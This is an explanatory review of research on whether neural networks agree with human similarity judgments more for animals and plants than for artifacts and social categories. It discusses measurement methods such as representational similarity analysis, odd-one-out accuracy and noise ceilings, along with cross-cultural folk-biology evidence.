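# Whether neural networks match human concepts better for natural kinds than for social categories

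## What is being compared, and how is agreement measured?

Human–model agreement is the degree to which a neural network compares, rates or sorts things the way people do. A neural network is a program that learns from examples, usually photographs or text, by adjusting many internal weights. Researchers give people and networks the same items, such as pictures of animals or names of jobs, and measure how closely their answers match. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call this agreement "alignment" in their survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*. Because "alignment" can also mean attempts to give AI systems human values, "agreement" is less ambiguous.

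Anthropologists have long reported that people in distant cultures sort animals and plants in similar ways. People seem to agree less about made objects, and even less about social groups. One possible explanation is that animals and plants fall into real groups that anyone who looks will find, whereas managers and friends exist only because people behave in certain ways. Neural networks can help test this because they learn from pictures and text without living in a human society. But the test works only if we know which concepts belong to which kind and what the agreement scores measure.

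### Four kinds of concept

A *natural kind* is a grouping that, on the usual view, exists in nature whether or not anyone classifies things that way. Chemical elements are the clearest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen. No atom can fall between them, so nobody has to decide where to draw the line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* counts elements that chemists make in a laboratory among the candidates, so a natural kind need not be found in the wild. Natural kinds also support prediction, so someone who learns the melting point of one lump of zinc knows it for the next. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts categories like "dog" and "water" with the class of round green things, which includes Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. Knowing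 that something belongs to that class tells you only that it is round and green.

An *artifact* is something people make for a purpose, such as a chair or a car. A *social category* is a grouping of people or their dealings that depends on social practice, such as an occupation, a political party or a friendship. Khalidi's example is "married person". Without customs and laws about marriage there would be no married people, though there would still be gold. The category is still informative. Khalidi points out that unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and how often they go to prison.

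An *evaluative concept*, such as "kind", "corrupt" or "fair", carries a judgment of good or bad. People can agree about who the mayor is and still disagree about whether the mayor is corrupt.

Philosophers dispute nearly all the boundaries between these types of category. Biological species used to be the standard example of natural kinds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls their status somewhat controversial. Everyday words also don't always match biological groups (calla lilies and canna lilies are not in the lily genus). Khalidi reports that many philosophers accept natural kinds of social phenomena and artifacts, such as money and canoes. Experimenters don't have to settle these disputes, but they do need to sort the items before looking at the scores, because moving doubtful items afterward can produce almost any pattern.

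Some of the doubtful items turn up often:

- **A pet.** A hamster belongs to a species, but it is a pet only because a household treats it as one. The same photograph can test a natural kind ("which animal is this?") or a social category ("pet or livestock?").
- **A weed.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of "culinary vegetables" that the grouping is not arbitrary but still reflects human interests. "Weed" works the same way, with a dash of evaluation added. Dandelions are a biological group, and weeds are whatever the gardener wants gone.
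- **A disease.** Measles has a virus behind it and looks fairly natural. Multiple-personality disorder is harder, because belief in the category may help to bring its members into being.
- **A race.** People often treat ethnic groups as if their members shared a hidden inner nature, as Khalidi notes. Treating a group that way doesn't make it a natural kind. The rules for who belongs to which race have changed from one country and century to another, which puts race with the social categories.
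- **Kinship.** Descent is a biological fact. But the English word "uncle" covers a mother's brother, a father's brother and an aunt's husband, who need not be a blood relative at all, and many other languages divide these men up differently. Kinship terms are social categories with a biological core.

### The prediction

The *folk-biology gradient* is the proposed ordering in which agreement is highest for living things, lower for artifacts and lowest for social categories. It was proposed for people, and predicting the same ordering for networks requires an explanation of why it occurs. People may agree about birds because feathers, beaks and wings occur together in the world, so any learner who sees enough animals ends up with the same group. If so, networks should match people best on living things, less well on artifacts such as chairs and cars, and worst on social categories such as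 occupations, parties and friendships. They should match people about as badly on evaluative concepts as on social categories, or worse. Similar scores across the categories, or the reverse ordering, would count against this explanation. The gradient doesn't cover natural kinds that aren't alive, such as gold and water.

### From lists of numbers to similarity

A network encodes each image, word or video as a list of numbers, called a vector, and this list is its *representation* of the item. An older word model called GloVe, for instance, gives each word 300 numbers. Image networks work in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list, and researchers often read the list off a layer near the end. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this with VGG-16, a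 network that learned to label photographs. They took its second-to-last layer, partly because that layer came closest to human judgments. (Picking the best layer flatters a network a little, though a study that does it for every kind of concept at least flatters them all.)

Similarity comes from comparing two lists. The *inner product* multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. To keep the arithmetic small, let a horse be (4, 3) and a zebra (3, 4). Their inner product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. The *cosine* then divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

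cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Dividing by the vectors' lengths can change which animals count as more similar. If a cow is (10, 0), its inner product with the horse is 40, compared with 24 between the zebra and the horse, but its cosine with the horse is only 0.80, which is lower than the zebra's. The horse is therefore more like the cow by inner product but more like the zebra by cosine. Mahner and colleagues used inner products, while *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses cosines.

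Outsiders cannot access the internal vectors of many large language models. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked the models to rate how related two things are on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings are behavior, and they may not match the models' vectors.

### Asking people what is alike

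The direct method with people is also to ask them. In a *pairwise rating* task, a person sees two items and rates how similar they are, usually on a numbered scale. Ogg and colleagues compared their models with eight people who had each used a slider to rate every pair in a set of 67 common words, which is 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 ratings per person. The workload grows quickly because doubling the number of items gives about four times as many pairs. The method also relies on people using the scale consistently throughout a long session, which is hard to do over thousands of pairs.

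In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least, instead of rating similarity on a scale. Picking the salmon from a dog, a wolf and a salmon counts as judging the dog and wolf more alike. *From photos to sketches* computes the similarity of two items as the share of trials, across all the third items shown with them, in which people kept the two together.

Much of the work on images draws on one collection of these choices, made with photographs from a database called THINGS. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 images. Those images make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the collection covers less than half a percent of them, and a given pair appears only about eight times on average. For this reason, Mahner and colleagues fitted a description with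 68 dimensions to the human choices instead of working from raw counts. It captured 91% of the variation that could be explained given the noise in the data.

The odd-one-out task has no single correct answer. Given a dog, a sheep and a wolf, a participant could pick the sheep because dogs and wolves are closely related, or the wolf because dogs and sheep both live on farms. The original task lets participants decide which basis to use. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version with 190 objects in which the instructions told people to judge by appearance, by concept and use, or by the setting where the objects occur.

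Even without such instructions, the format of the task affects whether people judge similarity by appearance or by meaning. Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025), in *What does perceived similarity measure?*, ran eight similarity tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, reaction-time tasks mainly reflected how things look, sorting tasks mainly reflected what they mean, and choice tasks such as the odd-one-out reflected both. The differences between tasks were smaller for abstract shapes. So if one study has people sort animals into piles and another times them as they tell faces apart, a gap between the two scores may come from the tasks.

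### Comparing two tables of similarities

A person rates items from 0 to 10, while a network has hundreds of numbers per item, and we can't tell which number in the network corresponds to which thought in the person. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed this problem for brain recordings and computer models by comparing tables of the similarities between pairs of items. Tables for the same items have the same shape whatever system they came from.

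For example, four animals form six pairs. Each pair has an average human similarity rating and a cosine similarity from the network. Researchers rank the pairs from most to least alike, once by the human ratings and once by the cosines. The less the two rankings differ, the closer the agreement.

| Pair | Human rating (0–10) | Human rank | Model cosine | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
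| dog–wolf | 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| wolf–eagle | 5 | 2 | 0.44 | 4 | 4 |
| dog–eagle | 4 | 3 | 0.48 | 3 | 0 |
| eagle–salmon | 3 | 4 | 0.52 | 2 | 4 |
| dog–salmon | 2 | 5 | 0.35 | 5 | 0 |
| wolf–salmon | 1 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. A value of 1 would mean the same order throughout, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

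*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends comparing the order of the numbers rather than their values, because there is seldom a good reason to expect a straight-line relation between two such tables. A cosine of 0.8 need not mean "twice as alike" as 0.4, and people may cluster most of their ratings in the middle of the scale. Neither affects the order. Where a model predicts many ties, the paper prefers Kendall's tau-a to Spearman's correlation, which can favor a crude model over the true one.

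The table also leaves out each animal's similarity to itself, which is perfect in both systems and would inflate the score. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses much the same method, with cosines, Spearman's correlation and only the entries for different items.

A score of 0.77 on four animals is weak evidence of agreement. One way to test such a result is to shuffle the animals' names and see how often the shuffled version scores at least as high. But four names have only 24 orderings, so even a perfect match would come up by chance about one time in 24. The software that Nili and colleagues wrote does not run this test on fewer than 20 items.

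The same invented data can also illustrate an odd-one-out experiment. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) defines *odd-one-out accuracy* as the share of triplets in which the network's odd one out matches the human choice. The network's odd one out is the item left after removing the most similar pair. Four animals make four triplets. If people choose as their ratings suggest, the network agrees with them on dog–wolf–eagle and dog–wolf–salmon but disagrees on the other two, both times because it puts the eagle too close to the salmon. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, where guessing would give 33%, even though its correlation is 0.77.

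### Noise, and the best score a model could get

Human data are noisy because people get tired, misread questions and differ from one another. *Reliability* is the extent to which a set of data would agree with a fresh set collected in the same way. A common way to estimate it is to split the participants into two random halves, average the data within each half and correlate the averages. Because each average uses only half the people, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), is then used to estimate the reliability for the full group, where r is the correlation between halves. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, did this with brain recordings from 61 people looking at photographs of Berlin streets. The correlation between halves was 0.578, which gave a reliability of 0.732 after correction.

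The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach, given how consistent the human data are. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that it is below 1 because even the true group pattern would not perfectly predict every individual. Nili and colleagues estimate a lower bound by correlating each participant's table with the average of everyone else's, and an upper bound by including the participant in that average, which inflates the correlation.

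That second estimate can be badly misleading, because each person's data correlate a little with an average that includes them. With pure noise from 61 people, it comes out at about 0.13. Tan and Deng found about this value before any picture appeared, when there was nothing to agree about and the lower bound was zero, so they measured their models against the lower bound.

A model's *share of ceiling* is its score divided by the noise ceiling on the same scale. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) uses a simple version, which correlates each of 30 people with the other 29, averages those correlations, and divides the model's correlation by that average.

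All of this bears directly on the folk-biology gradient, because unequal reliability can create a gradient out of nothing. Imagine a network whose true correlation with people is 0.8 for animals and also 0.8 for occupations. Noise pulls an observed correlation down according to a simple rule:

observed r = true r × √(human reliability × model reliability)

A network that gives the same vector every time has a reliability of 1, so only noise in the human data lowers the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8 for both animals and occupations, but the human data have a reliability of 0.9 for animals and 0.5 for occupations, the observed correlations are 0.8 × √0.9, or about 0.76, and 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57. This gap would look like support for the gradient, even though it comes entirely from the difference in reliability.

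The gap in reliability could itself result from a difference in the number of raters. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, nine times as many raters would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.9. A researcher who recruited 90 people to rate the animals and 10 to rate the occupations could therefore find this false gradient even if individual raters agreed equally well about both.

Reporting each correlation as a share of its ceiling corrects the problem in the example. A perfect model would score √0.9, about 0.95, on the animals and √0.5, about 0.71, on the occupations, and both observed correlations are 80% of their ceilings. However, the correlation and the ceiling must be on the same scale. Dividing by the reliability instead of its square root gives 84% for the animals and an absurd 113% for the occupations, so the model appears to match the occupations better. Squaring also changes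 the result, since the best network in Tan and Deng's study reached 51% of the ceiling as a correlation but explained only about a fifth of the reliable variance.

Each kind of concept therefore needs its own ceiling. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) does something similar, using judgments from 473 people to compute a separate human ceiling for each level of abstraction. But dividing by a ceiling cannot make up for unreliable data. At a reliability of 0.1 the ceiling is about 0.32, so an error of 0.1 in the observed correlation becomes an error of about 0.3 in the corrected one.

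The noise ceiling doesn't distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. If two raters place "banker" differently because one of them wasn't paying attention, dividing by the ceiling is the right thing to do. If they place it differently because they hold different views about bankers, the low ceiling is part of what the folk-biology gradient describes, and dividing by it hides that part. The raw correlation with individuals measures how well a network predicts a particular person, while share of ceiling measures how much of what people have in common the network captures. A gradient in raw correlation could come entirely from people disagreeing with each other. A gradient in share of ceiling would be a stronger finding, because it would mean that networks miss even the shared part of social concepts. Asking the same people twice would help to tell carelessness from disagreement, because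 only the careless raters would change their answers.

### Three things that studies call agreement

So far "agreement" has meant agreement in *similarity structure*, or whether the pairs that people find alike are the pairs that the network puts close together. Other studies try to recover people's *ratings on a named feature*, such as how dangerous an animal is or how safe a street looks, from the network's vectors. For words, one method is *semantic projection*, which places each word on a scale such as small to large by projecting its vector onto the line between the two ends. For images, researchers often fit a regression on some of the items and use it to predict the ratings of the rest. Still other studies look at *category membership*, checking whether the network gives an item the same label as people do.

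A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose it encodes danger in just one of its 300 numbers. A regression will predict danger ratings well from that number, but the cosine uses all 300, so danger will barely affect it. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an extreme example of two systems that both carry signals A and B. One devotes 99% of its units to A and 1% to B, and the other does the opposite. Regression would score the two systems as identical, because either signal can be recovered from either system. Representational similarity analysis would score them as very different, because it also reflects how many units carry each signal. Both results are right, since the two methods measure different things.

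In Tan and Deng's study, for example, the image network that best predicted people's ratings of the Berlin streets (how safe, beautiful or stressful they looked) had a correlation of 0.87 with those ratings, but it came last among the image-based models at matching the similarities in the same people's brain recordings. The comparison is limited because similarity between brain responses is not the same as judged similarity. In fact, the people's own ratings matched their recordings less well than any of the image models did. Still, the result shows that a good score on ratings guarantees little about the underlying arrangement of similarities.

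A network can also agree with people about similarity but not about a property such as danger. A scarlet kingsnake looks very much like a coral snake, so a network that places them close together will agree with most people about their similarity. But only the coral snake is dangerous to humans, and a network that has learned only appearance will get the danger rating wrong.

Category membership adds a boundary to similarity, so a network can match people on one without matching them on the other. People may judge a whale to be like a shark and still call it a mammal, so a network could match their similarity judgments and still classify the whale as a fish. A network could also label every dog and wolf correctly while its measure of similarity between dogs is unrelated to people's judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce the same sorted list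 by different methods.

Scores are even harder to compare when some methods are fitted to human data and others are not. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports odd-one-out accuracy both directly from the network's vectors and after learning a linear transformation that brings them closer to human choices, which it tests on objects not used to learn it. Semantic projection needs only the two ends of a scale, while a regression has to learn from a whole set of human ratings. If one study measures animals by unfitted similarity and another measures politicians by a fitted rating, the politicians may well get higher scores, but that would not be evidence against the gradient.

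## Do people agree with one another more about animals than about social categories?

If people agree about politicians or occupations as much as they agree about animals, then differences in human agreement can't explain why networks would match people better on animals, and some other explanation would be needed. The evidence about living things is old and fairly good. The evidence about social categories is much thinner, and some of it contradicts the idea that people agree less about them.

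### Plants and animals in Guatemala and Michigan

According to the anthropologist Brent Berlin, different cultures sort plants and animals into similar ranks. At the top are the kingdoms, animal and plant. Below them are life forms such as bird and tree, then groups such as robin and oak, and sometimes finer groups such as white oak and swamp white oak. The robin-and-oak level, which later researchers call the *generic species*, seems to matter most. People everywhere expect any plant or animal to belong to exactly one generic species, even if they can't name it.

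In one test of these ranks, 12 Itza' Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest and 21 people raised in Michigan each answered more than fifty questions about hidden properties. For example, if all black vultures can catch a certain blood disease, can all other vultures catch it, or all other birds? Both groups were fairly willing to extend a property as far as the generic species, such as squirrels or oaks, but much less willing to extend it further. When the Maya reasoned from a finer group, such as red squirrels, to all squirrels, 49% of their answers were "all". The Michigan group expected hidden properties to be shared by oaks or by elms rather than by trees in general, which is odd because Americans tend to know very little about trees. On one nature walk, American students had no name except "tree" for 75% of the species they saw.

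The researchers concluded that this expectation comes partly from the human mind, since people who can't tell a beech from an elm haven't learned it by looking at beeches and elms. If they are right, people could agree about living things because of something that a network trained on photographs would lack.

Other studies asked people to sort local species into piles and compared the results with biologists' classifications. Across Menominee, Maya and other American groups, the average correlation was 0.75 at the level of generic species and about 0.5 when higher levels were included. The mismatches often make sense, as when the Itza' put bats with birds.

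These correlations measure each group's agreement with biologists, which doesn't guarantee that the groups agree with each other. If two groups each correlate 0.75 with the biologists, their correlation with each other could be as low as 2 × 0.75² − 1 = 0.125. If they each correlate 0.5, it could be negative. The true correlations between groups are probably much higher than these minimums, but the comparison with biologists can't determine them.

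People can also recognize the same kinds of animals but disagree about which ones are likely to share a disease. In 1997 López, Atran and colleagues compared how Itza' Maya and Michigan undergraduates sorted and reasoned about local mammals. This and related work found that undergraduates reason mostly from taxonomy. They infer that a disease of one animal probably affects its close relatives. The Maya, who live off the local forest, more often think about which species eat each other or share a habitat. Stringer (2024) sees no conflict between universal patterns in folk biology and local ones, and the evidence fits that view.

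Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, attributes the bundles of features in living things, such as feathers and beaks, to how species form. After one species splits into two, each branch changes separately, so features accumulate together along each branch. Soil is just as natural, but its texture and color vary continuously and largely independently, so knowing that soil is red doesn't help much in predicting whether it is sandy. The K'ekchi Maya corn farmers Boster worked with mostly divided soil by value, into "good earth" and "bad earth". On this account, people agree where features come in bundles, which isn't true of everything natural and could be true of artifacts and social categories.

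### Bottles, jars and beliefs about categories

People can disagree about what to call artifacts while agreeing about which ones are similar. Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) showed 60 common containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups grouped the containers under names quite differently, and containers that share one English name could have several Spanish ones. But they agreed much more closely about which containers were alike. Agreement about artifacts would therefore look much lower than agreement about animals in a study of names, but might not in a study of similarity.

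Rhodes and Gelman (2009) asked 435 participants aged 5 to 18, from two communities, whether animal, artifact and social categories are natural or a matter of convention. Even young children treated animal categories as natural and artifact categories as more conventional. Answers about gender and race depended on a combination of the participant's age and community. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about social categories vary more than their beliefs about animal categories. It is less direct evidence about whether people agree on who belongs to a category, because people can agree on who the mayor is while regarding mayors as a pure convention.

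### Ten animals and ten politicians

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, compared animals with a social domain much more directly. They recruited 1,799 Americans online. Half judged ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), and half judged ten politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each participant compared a single target with all 36 pairs of the other nine items, answering questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. About 90 people judged each target.

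Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their first answer 88% of the time. So most of the disagreement between people reflected views they held steadily, at least for the length of the session, rather than carelessness.

To estimate how many versions of each concept participants held, the researchers then sorted people with similar answers into clusters. They used a *Chinese restaurant process*, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It treats participants as customers arriving one at a time and clusters as tables. If n people are already seated, a newcomer joins a table of x people with probability x/(n + 1) and takes an empty table with probability 1/(n + 1). So the second customer sits alone with probability 1/2, and the ninetieth with probability 1/90. The method therefore favors a few large clusters even before it takes the answers into account.

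The answers can outweigh that preference. Marti and colleagues set the noise level so that two people in the same cluster would agree on 88% of questions, the rate at which people agreed with themselves. Two people in different clusters would agree half the time by chance. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that two people share a cluster by 0.88/0.5 = 1.76, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. Over 36 questions, two people considered on their own would more likely than not share a cluster only if they disagreed on ten or fewer.

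Under this threshold, two people could count as having different concepts of a finch because they disagreed on eleven comparisons among penguins, whales and chickens, even if they would identify exactly the same birds as finches. The method counts the different ways people judge similarity. Folk taxonomy is mostly about which things belong together under a name, and people may agree much more about that.

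With up to 100 people per concept, the researchers found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They also estimated how many versions their sample had missed, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. The simplest form of the estimate is

total = clusters seen + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one person and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people formed 12 clusters, of which four had one person and two had two, the formula would add about four unseen clusters, for a total of 16. Marti and colleagues used a refined version and got totals of roughly 6 to 50, depending on the word. They summarize the results as at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns.

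Counting the variants of a concept can exaggerate disagreement, since one unusual person can create a new cluster. The chance that two randomly chosen people fall into the same cluster is more informative. This chance was estimated at about 14% to 70% for animals and about 13% to 33% for politicians. The most widely shared animal concept was shared far more than any politician concept, but the least shared animal concept was shared about as little as the least shared politician concept.

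*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), which gave the same task to language models, also estimates from the human data the probability that people hold more than one concept of a word. The estimate is 0.43 for animals (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48) and 0.69 for politicians (0.66 to 0.72). These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Marti and colleagues found a near-zero chance that any of their words had only one concept. That would put the probability of more than one near 1 in both domains. Murthy and colleagues used their own implementation of the clustering, which may explain the discrepancy. Both teams found more diversity for politicians than for animals, so the direction of that difference is more trustworthy than its size.

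Marti and colleagues repeated the comparison with features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" There were 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, so the ranges overlapped even more. Within each domain, people agreed much more on some features than on others. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Trump is rich and not humble, but they split over whether he is interesting. The kind of question seems to matter a great deal, since partly evaluative words like "graceful" and "interesting" divided people about animals as well as politicians.

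The choice of politicians also limits the study as a test of the gradient. Joe Biden is a person, not a social category like "president" or "Democrat". Americans also have strong and opposed feelings about many of the people on the list, and may feel much less strongly about plumbers and dentists. The experiment supports a difference between common animals and famous politicians, but it is a stretch to extend that to social categories in general.

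### The puzzling figure of 50%

Marti and colleagues also reported average agreement between people, but this did not differ significantly between animals and politicians. Agreement ranged from 33% to 62% across concepts and was 50% overall. They took this to mean that two randomly chosen people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

That interpretation can't be right if agreement simply means giving the same answer. Suppose a share p of people choose the whale and the rest choose the penguin. The chance that two random people match is

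p² + (1 − p)²

which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. If 90% of people choose the same animal, two random people match 82% of the time. An average of 50% would require nearly every question to split people down the middle, but Marti and colleagues had plenty of questions with lopsided answers. And no concept could score 33%. (With 90 people, the lowest possible average is about 49%.) They must have calculated something other than plain matching, and they don't spell out what. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people actually agree.

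With only ten concepts in each domain, a modest gap in average agreement could easily go undetected, which may explain the lack of a significant difference. Average agreement can also be the same when the number of clusters is very different. If a population is split into two equal camps that give opposite answers to every question, two random people match about half the time, and there are two clusters. If instead everyone has a stable but unique set of answers, and each question splits the population evenly, two random people still match about half the time, but there are as many clusters as people. So if Americans fall into a few camps about animals and many about politicians, there would be more clusters for politicians even if average agreement were the same.

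There is some evidence that people fall into distinct groups when they judge animals. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, point out that 55% of the participants in the earlier study thought a seal was more like a penguin than a whale. A seal is more like a whale in the kind of animal it is, but more like a penguin in where it lives and what it does. To test which basis people use, Duan and Lupyan wrote 150 questions whose answers depend on that choice, such as whether a lion is more like a horse (another mammal) or an alligator. About two-thirds of people relied consistently on one basis or the other. Most relied heavily on taxonomy, and a smaller group relied on it much less.

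They then asked 80 people about both animals and artifacts. One question was whether a train is more like a motorcycle, which is also a vehicle, or a platform, which is where you find trains. People who favored taxonomy for animals tended to favor it for artifacts, with a moderate correlation of 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. Still, this suggests that some disagreement about animals arises because some people take "similar" to mean "the same kind of thing", whether they are comparing animals or artifacts.

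### Hard cases and abstract words

Researchers can also create or remove a gradient by choosing which cases to ask about. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) compared ten political words, such as "justice" and "freedom", with ten very common words, such as "day", "sun" and "friend". The researchers deliberately asked about borderline cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether it is justice to steal a thief's stolen property. They found about five concepts per word in both groups. This is weak evidence against the gradient, because the common words included "friend", "love" and "good", which are themselves social or evaluative. Almost any word will also divide people if the examples are awkward enough. For example, the researchers asked whether "sun" applies to a star that orbits a planet.

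People also disagree about clear cases. They can all recognize a happy face and still differ about how well the word "happy" fits it. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in the faces. They disagreed more about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous. But when they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

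How much people agree about a word may depend more on how abstract it is than on whether it is social. Liu and colleagues report that Wang and Bi (2021) found large individual differences in how people represent word meanings, particularly for abstract words such as "relationship" and "scenery". "Relationship" is a social word, while "scenery" usually isn't. If abstractness drives disagreement, people should disagree more about "justice" than about "dog", but they might not disagree much more about "dentist" than about "chair".

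### Kinship and the comparison of languages

Kinship fits the gradient least well. Boster describes a comparison of words for siblings in 245 societies. Distinguishing the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and whether the sibling is older or younger gives eight kinds of sibling. These can be grouped under words in 4,140 ways, but only 12 of those groupings occur regularly. About 10% of the societies use the English system, in which the choice between "brother" and "sister" depends only on the sibling's sex. Societies therefore disagree about which system to use but choose from a short list, so a social category can be tightly constrained even though it depends on social practice.

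Similarity judgments about relatives are less stable. When 116 American high school students picked the most different term from sets of three kinship terms, they tended to treat "grandfather" as closer to "grandson" than to "father". Boster notes that adding "my" to each term reverses this. Most people then pick "my grandson" as the most different, because they think of two older men and a boy instead of the reciprocal relationship between grandfather and grandson.

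Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared word meanings across 41 languages. They used word vectors learned from text in each language to find each word's 100 nearest neighbors. If the neighbors of "uncle" in one language translate into the neighbors of "uncle" in another, in roughly the same order, the word's meaning is similar in the two languages. Words for number, quantity and kinship matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artifacts matched much less well.

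This result seems nearly opposite to the gradient, with a social domain near the top and natural kinds well below it, but domains whose words form a tight system score higher under this method. "Uncle" will be close to "aunt", "father" and "mother" in almost any language, even if languages differ on which men count as uncles. The neighbors of "goat" depend more on whether people write about goats mostly in connection with farming, cooking or sacrifice. The result reflects how people write about things, and people who write about animals differently might still sort the animals themselves in the same way.

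In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about abstractness from those results, because the earlier words came from 21 hand-picked domains and were mostly concrete. They instead sampled 10,000 words ranging from abstract to concrete, using Wikipedia in different languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of 35 languages. More concrete words had more similar meanings across languages. When the researchers mixed the essays so that each collection contained writers from all 35 language backgrounds, the effect vanished, which suggests that it came from differences between the languages and not from concrete words being easier to measure.

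They also found that languages agree more about the relations among closely related words than among distant ones, and that this explains more of the variation than concreteness does. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because kinship words can keep the same relations to each other in every language even while languages differ about how family relates to religion or property. If concreteness determined agreement, there would be more agreement about "goat" than about "fairness", as the gradient predicts, but not necessarily more about "goat" than about "chair".

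### How firm is the gradient in people?

The evidence that people agree more about animals than about social categories is strongest for classification. People in very different societies recognize much the same groups at the level of robins and oaks, and it would be surprising if their political parties or occupations matched as closely. The evidence is much weaker for judgments of similarity. Americans consistently disagree about whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale, and the evidence that they disagree more about social concepts comes largely from judgments of famous politicians. Agreement about the similarity of artifacts may not fall between the levels for animals and social categories, since speakers of different languages agreed closely about containers. Kinship doesn't rank lowest in agreement, judging by the evidence from text.

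This complicates testing networks, because most tests use similarity, where the human pattern is least certain. If a network matches people equally well on animals and artifacts, the reason might be that people agree with one another about both. It is safer to predict only that human–model agreement should be higher for common animals than for abstract or politically contested concepts. Even then, a lower raw score for politicians could just reflect greater disagreement among people, which lowers the noise ceiling.

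## Do vision models match people better on living things than on made objects?

If the structure of the world explains why people agree about living things, image networks should match people better on animals and plants than on cars and furniture. In the most direct test, from 2018, networks matched people best on animals, but cars came a close second, well ahead of fruits and vegetables. Later work with better networks hasn't found a general advantage for living things either, but it suggests that networks have particular trouble with made objects that belong together because of a social practice, such as sport or monarchy.

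### Six sets of photographs

In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) compared networks with people on six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixed set called "various". More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs from 0 to 10, giving ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set. Because people compared photographs only within a set, the single-domain sets measure agreement about differences within a domain, such as whether a monkey is more like a bear or a bird, and not about where one domain ends and another begins.

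The main networks were four well-known image classifiers of the time, all trained to sort 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The researchers took each network's vectors from the last layer before classification, computed the inner product for every pair of photographs, and correlated the results with the average human ratings. One of the networks, VGG, did best on every set. The table gives its R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in people's ratings that the network accounts for.

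| Domain | Raw R² | Human reliability | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The last column is the raw R² divided by the reliability, not by its square root, because R² is already squared. This works only if the reliability describes the average of all ten ratings. Peterson and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The reliabilities may be correlations between two halves of five ratings each, which could explain how an adjusted version of VGG later reached 0.67 on furniture, above the supposed ceiling of 0.65. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula would raise the reliability to 0.79 for furniture and 0.95 for animals, and the shares of ceiling would fall to 0.61 for animals, 0.56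 for cars, 0.37 for fruits, 0.35 for vegetables and 0.24 for furniture. The order is the same either way, so it is safer to rely on than the exact shares.

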